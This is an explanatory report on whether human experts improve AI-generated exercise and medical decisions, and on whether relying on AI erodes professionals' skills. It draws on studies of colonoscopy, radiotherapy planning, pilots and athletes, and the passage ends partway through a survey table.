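*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time might be right 75% of the time together, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

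The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed greater gains. Exercise prescription involves both, since a coach who drafts a plan with a chatbot is creating content and a physiotherapist who chooses between "approve" and "reject" is making a decision. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the analysis also found that collaboration helped when the humans were better than the model and did harm when the model was better.

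Some arithmetic shows why a better AI is harder to improve. Assume that every change to an unsafe plan makes it safe and every change to a sound plan spoils it. A reviewer then increases the number of good plans only if:

e·d > (1 − e)·f

As before, e is the share of plans that are unsafe, d is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of sound plans she changes. In the earlier example, Reviewer A corrected 8 unsafe plans and spoiled 2 sound ones out of 200 plans a week, so patients got 6 more good plans than the software alone would have given them.

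Now suppose the software improves until only 2 of the 200 plans are unsafe, and she works exactly as before:

Unsafe plans corrected = 2 × 0.80 = 1.6

Sound plans spoiled = 198 × 0.0105 = 2.1

She now spoils slightly more plans than she fixes. A study that measured only accuracy would conclude that the clinic should do without her.

This conclusion could be badly wrong for exercise, because the two mistakes are not equally serious. If she needlessly slows a healthy woman's walks, the woman loses some fitness, but if she misses the man's beta-blocker, he may end up in hospital. Suppose an unsafe plan does ten times as much harm as a spoiled one. She then prevents 16 units of harm each week and causes 2.1, so her review is still well worth having. It may not be worth having for a beginner's stretching routine, where the worst plan is hardly more harmful than a dull one.

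*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* partly rebuts the analysis. It re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that most of the research gave participants little chance to learn. When people received explanations from the AI and also found out whether their answers were right, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. Without this feedback, explanations were associated with the pair doing worse than the better of the two alone. The reanalysis compared different studies, so it can't prove that feedback caused the difference.

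Physiotherapists also get poorer feedback than most participants in experiments. If a patient's knee hurts after a session, the plan may have been too hard, or the pain may have another cause, such as digging the garden.

### Tutors who overruled correct advice

Underreliance can cost as much as following wrong advice. In Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. They did 20 tasks with each version of the software, and the AI was right in 16 of every 20. The averages for the version that showed only the AI's verdict come to about:

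| Correct judgements | Tutors | Laypeople | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (16 tasks) | 12.7 | 13.9 | 16 |
| When the AI was wrong (4 tasks) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total out of 20 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 16 |

The tutors were better at resisting wrong advice, but this helped them little because the AI gave only four wrong verdicts. They lost more than they gained, because they also rejected correct advice. Adding a written explanation made people reject less of the correct advice but accept more of the wrong advice. Neither group reached the AI's 80% accuracy with any version.

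Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise, but the tutors may not have been experts at this task. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the laypeople. They seem to have had some of an expert's confidence without the extra skill. The same could be true of a personal trainer with a weekend certificate who overrules an app's advice on osteoporosis.

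More experienced professionals may also be more reluctant to take advice from an algorithm. epocrates reports that this reluctance, called algorithm aversion, appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise. Experts' resistance is useful when the advice is bad, as it was in many of the experiments on automation bias, but it leads to worse decisions when the advice is usually good.

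### Doctors with and without AI

The evidence from medicine is slightly more favourable to human-AI teams than Vaccaro and colleagues' average. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by the physician Rajiva Gupta in the Hindustan Times. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises the analysis similarly, saying that AI generally helped clinicians but that teams beat both partners less often than expected.

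A gain of seven points is a reason for a doctor to use AI, but a company deciding whether to add a doctor to its AI needs to know how the two together compare with the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from teams but usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked at studies that tested clinicians alone, clinicians with a language model, and the model alone. They found that the team did not always beat the model, and they call the evidence highly uncertain.

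In one such experiment, doctors gained little from using GPT-4. The model alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors who used it scored 76%, according to epocrates.

The best argument for teams is that people and AI tend to make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research using written cases rather than patients, in which groups of several people and several AI models made the most reliable diagnoses because one could often compensate when the other failed. Hiltzik cites a Dutch breast-screening study in which AI missed some cancers that human readers caught, and found about as many that the radiologist had missed. One physiotherapist checking one app has less to draw on than a large group, but she can still benefit if she and the app rarely make the same mistakes.

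### MIRA and the simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) tested MIRA, an AI that managed cases by itself. MIRA worked in a simulated hospital record system, where it could question patients, order tests, diagnose and prescribe treatment. A second AI played each patient and answered from a real patient's notes.

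On 311 cases covering eight conditions, such as appendicitis and pneumonia, MIRA made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians working in the same setup managed 78.1%, and a separate group of six doctors, four of them still in specialist training, 71.1%. MIRA was also more thorough, requesting a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the board-certified physicians.

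This seriously challenges Dergaa and colleagues' claim that AI lacks clinical judgement however large the model becomes. Even if MIRA lacked such judgement, it was right more often than the doctors on a well-defined diagnosis.

But the simulation kept doctors from using much of their skill. They questioned the patient by text chat, so they could not see signs of pain such as wincing. MIRA didn't examine anyone either. When it requested an examination, it received findings from the record of a real hospital visit, where somebody had already examined the patient. An exercise app used at home has no such findings unless a professional has examined the user or the user can describe the problem well.

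Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with doctors, but not with a team of doctors and MIRA, and they say real-world studies are still needed. MIRA's treatment was also as good as or better than the doctors', but this was emergency care, such as prescribing drugs and scheduling surgery. The difficult part of treating a patient with knee osteoarthritis is often deciding how many squats he should do this week.

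### Better diagnoses in Kenya, but similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. AI Consult read their notes during the consultation and raised a red alert if it judged something to be wrong or harmful. The officers could ignore its alerts.

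Experts reviewed the notes of 2,000 consultations. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish that the AI prevented failures.

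Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and 1 extra failure per 1,000 patients. Preventing close to 13 failures per 1,000 would matter to a large health service. Only about 2% of patients in each group had a treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. Two weeks may also be too short for the effects of better care to appear.

Underreliance on the AI may also have limited the benefit. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 cases. In some of these, the officer may have had a good reason that they didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test, but this seems unlikely to explain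 most of them.

Professionals can also stop using a tool. In a British study that Hiltzik describes, about 100 medical groups received AI stethoscopes that detected some signs of heart failure better than ordinary ones. Within a year, 40% of the groups had abandoned them, mainly because they added work.

In the Kenyan trial the AI checked the officers' work, the reverse of a physiotherapist checking an app. No group of patients was treated by AI alone, so the trial can't show what the officers contributed. It shows that experts can prefer one set of treatment plans even when patients' results aren't measurably better. The high scores for the expert's programmes in the orthopaedic study may not mean better results for patients either.

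### Autonomy within limits

If experts sometimes make good advice worse, they could set the limits and leave the details to the AI. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set the targets and limits, and UpDoc can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

Cardiac rehabilitation, the supervised return to exercise after a heart problem, could work similarly. A physiotherapist might set an upper limit of 104 beats a minute for the man on the beta-blocker, after an exercise test done while he was taking his usual medication. The app could lengthen his walks or slow him down, but it could not raise the limit, and it would have to end the session if he reported chest pain or dizziness. This is safer than a doctor's general permission to exercise, because the limit still restricts the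 app in week six.

If the physiotherapist used her four hours a week to set limits for 20 new heart patients instead of approving 200 plans, she would have 12 minutes for each patient instead of 72 seconds for each plan. Twelve minutes is enough time to read a patient's referral letter and ask about their tablets.

This approach has two weaknesses. Insulin dosing can rely on blood sugar, which insulin is meant to change. Heart rate is a less direct guide to whether exercise is safe, so the app would depend on the man to notice and report his symptoms. A limit can also go out of date. If his doctor doubles his beta-blocker dose, 104 may become too high, and the app will apply it at every session until somebody corrects it. The limit should therefore expire after a few weeks, or as soon as his medication changes.

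Low-risk fitness advice usually wouldn't need limits set by a clinician. The company could build in a cap on how fast training increases and tell users when to stop and see a doctor. Paying a professional to approve a healthy 30-year-old's jogging plan every week would probably cost more than a $9.99 subscription, and the evidence gives little reason to think this would make the plan much better.

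### Who answers for the decision?

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, doctors at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue for a larger role for clinicians in a 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But they argue that treatment has no single correct answer, because someone must choose which risks a particular patient should take. They think a clinician should take responsibility for that choice and its result.

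This is a good reply to anyone who would replace doctors because of MIRA's results. Suppose the man wants to walk up the hill to his daughter's house, which takes his heart rate to 110. The technically correct answer is no. A physiotherapist who knows how much the visits mean to him might watch him climb a similar slope and then let him try the hill with two rests, and a test of diagnostic accuracy couldn't show whether she was right.

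Parsons and Rodman also believe that clinicians weigh options differently when they know they will have to answer for the outcome. This is plausible, but accountability could make their decisions worse as well as better. A physiotherapist who fears a complaint might limit every heart patient to gentle walking, and the patients would lose much of the benefit of exercise. If she were responsible for the advice but had no control over it, she would also become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Parsons and Rodman partly guard against this by saying that ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision", which rules out a doctor who signs 200 plans without reading them.

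Their argument is much weaker for ordinary fitness. A healthy adult can decide for herself whether to run five kilometres or six, and she bears the risk of sore legs. She doesn't need a clinician to take responsibility for that risk, though the company should still answer for a defective plan.

### Dividing the work case by case

Another possibility is to give each decision to the human or the AI, whichever makes it better, without requiring the other's approval. This follows from the finding that collaboration helps when the human is stronger and hurts when the AI is. In cardiac rehabilitation, software could do the arithmetic and track every session, while the physiotherapist judged the man's breathlessness and decided about the hill.

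It is hard to know in advance whether the AI or the expert will do better. MIRA was more accurate than the board-certified physicians overall but only matched them on pancreatic cancer, and nobody has comparable figures for most exercise decisions. An average can also mislead in a single case. The man on the beta-blocker looks like any other 60-year-old in the app, so a rule that sent only unusual patients to the physiotherapist would miss him unless the app had asked about his medication. How services can sort cases by risk is therefore as important as how they divide them between the app and the expert.

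Gupta, in Hindustan Times, recommends that India start by automating low-risk administrative tasks and hand over clinical tasks only after testing and auditing the systems on Indian patients. A fitness company could reasonably start further along, with AI advising healthy users and a human advising those who report symptoms. A cardiac clinic should start with the physiotherapist setting the app's limits and taking responsibility for them, and give the app more freedom only if the clinic's patients do well. To find out whether she should also approve each plan, the clinic would have to compare injuries, hospital visits and fitness gains with and without her approval, a trial that nobody appears to have run.

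## Does relying on AI advice erode professional skill?

If software sets most of a clinic's heart-rate zones and the physiotherapist sets only the difficult ones, she gets much less practice. After a year or two she may set them less well and be slower to notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have looked for this loss of skill in doctors who examine the bowel, staff who plan radiotherapy and airline pilots, with mixed results. None of these studies followed coaches, trainers or physiotherapists.

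### How practice disappears

Routine cases are the easiest to automate, so software usually takes them over first. Suppose the physiotherapist sets exercise intensity for 20 new heart patients a week, 18 of them straightforward. She makes 900 of these decisions in a 45-week working year. If software sets the intensity for the straightforward patients, she makes 90 a year.

She also gets less feedback on her own judgement. She used to learn something about it when she chose a zone and the patient came back exhausted. If the software chose the zone, she learns mainly about the software, and only if somebody tells her what happened.

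She also learns less about each patient. To choose a zone herself, she had to ask the man about his tablets and watch him climb a few stairs. She can approve the AI's choice without doing either, so by week six she may know very little about him even if her general skill is intact. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes losing track of a situation from losing a skill. A physiotherapist who has lost track of a patient can catch up by reading his notes and talking to him, but one who can no longer judge exertion needs practice.

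The two patients a week who still need her decision are the hardest, such as a man who fainted last month. These two may teach her more than the 18 easy cases, but the easy cases show her what a normal response to exercise looks like, and without that she will find it harder to recognise an abnormal one. If the software goes down, she has to decide for all 20 patients again.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plant operators. Automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions, but employers still rely on them to take over when something goes wrong. As automation improves, operators get less practice and are less prepared when it fails.

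### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deskilling from upskilling inhibition, in which people miss the chance to develop a skill. Never-skilling is an extreme form of upskilling inhibition, in which a trainee fails to acquire a skill because the system did the work from the start. Mis-skilling means learning the system's errors as correct practice.

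A running coach who wrote marathon plans for 15 years and then left them to an app would be deskilled if he could no longer work out how to rebuild a runner's training after flu. Never-skilling might affect a newly qualified physiotherapist whose software has always decided when patients move to the next stage after knee surgery. She may never have learned to judge from the swelling and the patient's walk whether the knee is ready. Another physiotherapist would be mis-skilled if, after seeing hundreds of heart-rate zones based on age alone, he worked without software and still set a zone of 112 to 128 beats a minute for a patient on a beta-blocker.

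A clinic would need different tests for deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. It can detect deskilling by comparing an expert's unaided performance with her own earlier results. A trainee has no earlier results, so to detect never-skilling the clinic would have to compare him with people who trained without the software. To detect mis-skilling, it would have to check whether a person's errors match the software's, because the number of errors might not change much.

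Mis-skilling is especially dangerous in a reviewer. A mis-skilled physiotherapist makes the same mistakes as the software, so she could miss nearly all of them even if she reads every plan carefully. A deskilled one may still catch some, because her own mistakes are different.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

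Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI. According to Sánchez, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before AI was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study measured unaided performance in real patients, which few studies of AI do, and the fall in detection was large. But it was observational and had no comparison group of centres that had never introduced AI. Detection might have fallen anyway because of a longer-term trend or the time of year. A heavier workload could also reduce detection by leaving doctors less time to inspect the bowel.

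The mix of patients may also have changed. In later data from Norway, people who came for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer had about two and a half times the odds of a sizeable polyp compared with people who came because of symptoms. If fewer check-up patients had colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Statistical adjustment can help only with differences that were recorded.

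Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, not as proof. Gan and Gan note that the study cannot separate a loss of skill from a change in effort or in the mix of patients.

Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like, so a change in attention seems more likely. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI detection. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box on the screen might search less actively without it. This would still be bad for the patient, but the doctor might recover quickly once she noticed the habit.

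### A contrary result from Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, as a substitute for the adenoma detection rate.

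| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. These doctors found polyps less often in patients with that disease. After adjustment for such differences, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before they had the AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase.

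This trial is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a rate of about 23% to 31% after the AI was removed, so it does not rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and removing the AI would have had little effect on a doctor who never relied on it.

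The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when Pedersen and colleagues last tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients but not others. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

If they are right, this is only partly reassuring for a physiotherapy clinic. When a physiotherapist who uses an app for most of her patients has to work without it, she will usually have little notice, because the power has failed or the app does not cover a patient's problem. She will not have had months to recover any lost skill. She is more like the Polish doctors, who moved between working with AI and working without it.

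A study by Okumura and colleagues in Japan is more reassuring. Over three years, endoscopists maintained their detection rates in the colonoscopies they did without AI, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. Pedersen and colleagues caution that people also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, reasonably describes the research on deskilling in colonoscopy as inconsistent.

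The colonoscopy findings apply best to tasks in which an expert watches for something, such as a physiotherapist looking for a patient who shifts her weight off a sore knee. If software had marked such movements on video for months, the physiotherapist might watch less closely when the software was off. The findings apply less well to setting the intensity of a walking plan, because an expert can't tell from the plan alone that a drug is missing from it.

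### Pilots' hands and pilots' reasoning

Casner and colleagues (2014), whose study Gan and Gan summarise, tested airline pilots' physical and mental skills separately in a simulator. Pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control (holding the aircraft on its path by hand) better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as knowing where the aircraft is without a moving map and deciding what to do next.

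The result fits a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused cognitive and accuracy-based skills fade faster than physical ones. But physical skills fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precise approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked recent flying to manual handling in simulator tests.

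These last two studies compared pilots with one another, so they do not show that automation caused anyone's skill to decline. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both practise more and be better at it. Still, the studies are a reason not to assume that 20 years of experience will protect the skills of an expert who has not practised for the last two years.

A physiotherapist uses partly physical skills, similar to flying by hand, to feel how far a stiff knee will bend or support a patient's weight while they stand. Designing a programme is closer to the pilots' mental work. The physiotherapist has to keep track of what the patient has done, predict how they will respond, choose the next step and notice when the plan no longer suits them. If the comparison holds, a physiotherapist's ability to design programmes would fade before the ability to examine a knee.

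Software is also taking over programme design much faster than hands-on examination, because an app cannot examine a patient by touch. Physiotherapists who see patients in person will therefore keep practising examination, the skill that probably lasts longer anyway. Those who work remotely and approve plans from a queue may practise neither skill.

The comparison with pilots has limits because a pilot controls a machine that responds the same way every time, while two patients with the same scan can respond very differently to the same exercise. Watching for compensatory movement also depends more on perception than on manual skill, so the colonoscopy studies may be a better guide to it than the pilot studies.

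### A year of AI radiotherapy planning

Radiotherapy planning resembles exercise prescription much more closely. Specialists called dosimetrists design a plan that gives the tumour a high dose of radiation while sparing healthy tissue. As with exercise, there may be several good plans for the same patient, and the dose matters a great deal.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) studied a North American hospital system during its first year of using AI to draft these plans. The 42 participants were doctors, physicists, dosimetrists and administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff think aloud as they worked.

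The AI improved the usual measures, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to produce three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He said he used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but that this now happened less often.

By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists successfully made a plan without AI, but they took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable.

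This evidence is suggestive but weak. People can overestimate or underestimate their own skills, and Ehsan and colleagues did not test everyone's planning before and after the AI arrived. Slower planning may also matter less than worse planning, and the study does not show that the dosimetrists' unaided plans had become unsafe. During the year, the researchers also added a feature that showed who had changed a plan and why, so the staff were not using the AI alone.

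The study is more convincing about why managers might miss a loss of skill. One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The hospital's figures on speed and plan quality measured the staff and the AI working together, so they could have kept improving while the staff's unaided performance got worse. A physiotherapy clinic that counted only finished plans and patient complaints could miss a loss of skill for the same reason.

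Experience again seemed to help. Veteran staff appeared to know when to distrust the AI and paid closer attention to unusual cases, while some newer staff had a false sense of security even with complex cases. Ehsan and colleagues worry most about never-skilling among people who had not fully learned to plan by hand before the AI arrived.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, whose users may have to approve so many actions in a row that they stop paying attention. Their general claim is too sweeping, given the results from Norway and Japan. Part of their evidence is the radiotherapy study, so the two papers are not independent support.

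Little of the wider debate rests on measurement. The systematic part of Natali and colleagues' review covered 22 publications on AI and deskilling in medicine. Six were based on interviews, and the rest were reviews, essays or opinion pieces. The specialties included radiology, cardiology, geriatrics and psychiatry, but not physiotherapy. The argument that AI erodes the skills of coaches and exercise professionals therefore relies on comparison with other jobs. Testing it would take a study like the one in Norway, with exercise plans instead of colonoscopies.

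### Repeating a biased AI's errors

Experimental evidence indicates that people can pick up an AI's errors and repeat them when they no longer have its advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments in which members of the public and students imagined they were doctors. They looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. The rule was simple. For half of the participants, a majority of dark cells meant that the patient had the disease.

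In the third experiment, 243 people classified 60 pictures. Two groups saw an AI recommendation with each picture, and a third group saw none. The AI was right about 50 pictures and wrong about all ten in which 60% of the cells were dark. Everyone then classified another 25 pictures without the AI, including five with the same proportion of dark cells.

Before they started, the group without AI and one of the groups with AI read a warning that such systems "are not infallible" and could be biased.

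| Errors on pictures with 60% dark cells | First 60 pictures | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

People who had never seen the AI's advice found the task easy. Those who had used the advice without a warning made four times as many errors after the AI was turned off, even though they knew the rule and could see the cells. They had learned the AI's mistake, which is called mis-skilling.

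The warning had little effect while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, the error rate was 15% in the warned group and 24% in the unwarned group. This difference is half of the gap between the unwarned group and the people who never used AI, but it was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute emphasise that the warned group also did not differ significantly from the group without AI. This does not show that the warning restored normal performance, because the warned group still made more than twice as many errors as the group without AI.

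In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. While the AI was on, students given the first wording made fewer errors than those given no information, but the groups did not differ significantly after it was turned off. The warning had a clearer effect in the second experiment, which had 198 participants. After the AI was turned off, those who had read the warning made errors on 13% to 14% of the critical pictures, compared with 24% to 31% for those who had not.

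Participants also classified pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely than those who had not to classify these pictures in the direction of its bias. In the first two experiments, the warnings did not significantly change this tendency. Warnings may therefore help people reject errors they can check, but help less in unclear cases, which are common in rehabilitation.

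The conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a clinic. The participants were not professionals, they had learned the rule only minutes earlier, and the third experiment took about 13 minutes. A physiotherapist with ten years' training and practice has much more knowledge to help her recognize an AI's errors. But she might use the software for years, and its errors would be harder to see than a majority of dark cells. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

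The app that moved older women through a knee programme too slowly could have this kind of lasting effect on the physiotherapists who used it. If a clinic discovered the bias and removed the app, its physiotherapists might still hold older women back because slow progress had come to look normal. The clinic would then need to check its staff's plans as well as the software's.

### Can AI teach the skill instead?

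AI can also show people things they would have missed, which could make them better at the task. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared six newly trained endoscopists. Three had learned with AI that marked polyps on the screen, and three had learned without it. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist then did without AI.

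The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seemed to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although many of the inspection times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to look more thoroughly, which is the opposite of never-skilling.

The result comes from 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Detection rates vary widely between endoscopists, and ranged from 22% to 46% among the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial before any of them had used AI. One unusually careful doctor among the three who trained with AI could explain much of a five-point difference.

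Even so, trainees could plausibly learn from this kind of AI. It marks a spot on the screen, and the trainee can immediately check whether a polyp is there. A student physiotherapist could learn in the same way from software that marks a leaning trunk on a video of a squat. An app that produces a finished 12-week programme gives the student much less to learn from, because they cannot see why it prescribes three sets instead of two and will not know for weeks whether that works well.

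How people use the AI probably matters as much as what it shows them. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Gan and Gan, the effect of AI help on how well people learned a set of programming tools depended on how they used it. A student who asks the software to explain its plan may learn more than one who copies the plan. Similarly, athletes may learn to judge their own effort with an app's help, or they may stop trying to.

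### Which skills can experts afford to lose?

Some professional skills stop being useful. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports an example that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at The MetroHealth System in Ohio, gave at a conference. He had worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. According to Chehade, surgeons 15 or 20 years later could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

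This suggests that losing a skill does not always harm patients. But it is one surgeon's recollection, and he was referring to many complications, not all. His fear may also have been reasonable at the time, because a patient who bled in the third of those 20 years still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen, whatever instruments came later.

Gan and Gan offer a more formal argument for why an organisation might sensibly let a skill decline. In their model, an organisation pays for its staff to practise because skilled people catch errors. An automated checker catches errors too, so the better it is, the less the organisation gains from practice while the checker is working. In one of their numerical illustrations, the organisation with the best checker stops routine practice altogether:

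| Share of errors caught | Weaker checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The figures come from a model, not from a workplace, but they show both sides of the bargain. If these rates stayed fixed and p were the share of time that the checker was down, the organisation with the best checker would catch more errors overall as long as:

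99.3(1 − p) + 21.5p > 86.8(1 − p) + 75.0p

This is true whenever p is below about 0.19, so the best checker would have to be down nearly a fifth of the time before the organisation did worse on average. In the model, staff also start to rebuild their skill as soon as the checker fails, which makes the trade-off look even better.

However, a low average cost does not protect people who need help while the software is down. If a cardiac clinic's software failed for a day, its staff might miss nearly four out of five unsafe plans. Gan and Gan therefore treat a minimum rate of detecting unsafe plans without the software as a separate goal from the lowest average cost. That minimum seems worthwhile for heart patients, but a gym that offers stretching routines could wait until the software was working again.

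The calculation also assumes that people know when the software has failed. A surgeon can see that a patient is bleeding, but an app that gives a man on a beta-blocker a target heart rate of 112 to 128 beats a minute appears to be working normally. The app could be available all year and still give him a range that is too high, because the drug slows his heart. Someone has to recognise the error before anyone can decide to work without the software, and recognising it takes some of the skill the software was supposed to replace.

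Losing a skill therefore matters if someone still needs it to detect the software's failures or to work without the software. The physiotherapist can safely forget how to work out 80% of 160 in her head, since a calculator will do. She still needs to remember that beta-blockers lower the heart rate, and how a man looks and breathes when he is working too hard, because she would use this knowledge to discover that the zone was wrong.

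Not every expert has to keep every skill. A clinic with six physiotherapists might manage with two who can design a cardiac programme from scratch, as long as the other four can tell when a plan looks wrong and can reach one of those two before the patient starts. A personal trainer who works alone has no colleague to consult, so he has to keep both skills or refer the client to someone who has them.

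## What happens to the judgement of the person being trained?

A physiotherapist can't feel her patient's chest tighten, so her judgement depends partly on what he tells her. This matters especially for the man on the beta-blocker, because she relies on his rating of his effort. If he has learned to trust his watch, he may see a heart rate below his target and call the walk easy even though he is short of breath. His rating would then only repeat the watch's reading, and she wouldn't learn that he was struggling to breathe.

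A coach has the same problem when an athlete answers "How do you feel?" by repeating a recovery score. Suppose an app misses 20 of every 100 days on which a runner is too tired to train hard, and the runner, going by feel, misses 30. These figures are invented. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of those days that both miss is:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 days in 100

A coach who eases the session whenever either the app or the runner reports tiredness would miss 6 of those days, or 20 if the runner only repeats the app's score. Easing off on either report also causes more false alarms, and in practice the app and the runner would make some of the same mistakes. Still, the runner's report is much less useful if it copies the app's.

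A systematic review cited by Han and Fan (2026) in *The associations between wearable device feedback perception and athletes’ training load management* found that athletes' own reports were sometimes a better guide to how they were responding to training than common objective measures.

### A survey of 381 athletes

Chen (2026), in *Association pathways between AI training recommendation dependence and athletes’ psychological characteristics*, surveyed 381 Chinese athletes aged 16 to 25. They came mainly from university teams, professional teams and training centres, and all had used software that recommends changes to training rather than only displaying data. They rated 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Chen combined the ratings into five scores. The statements below are paraphrased.

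| Score | Example of a statement | Average |
|---|---|---|
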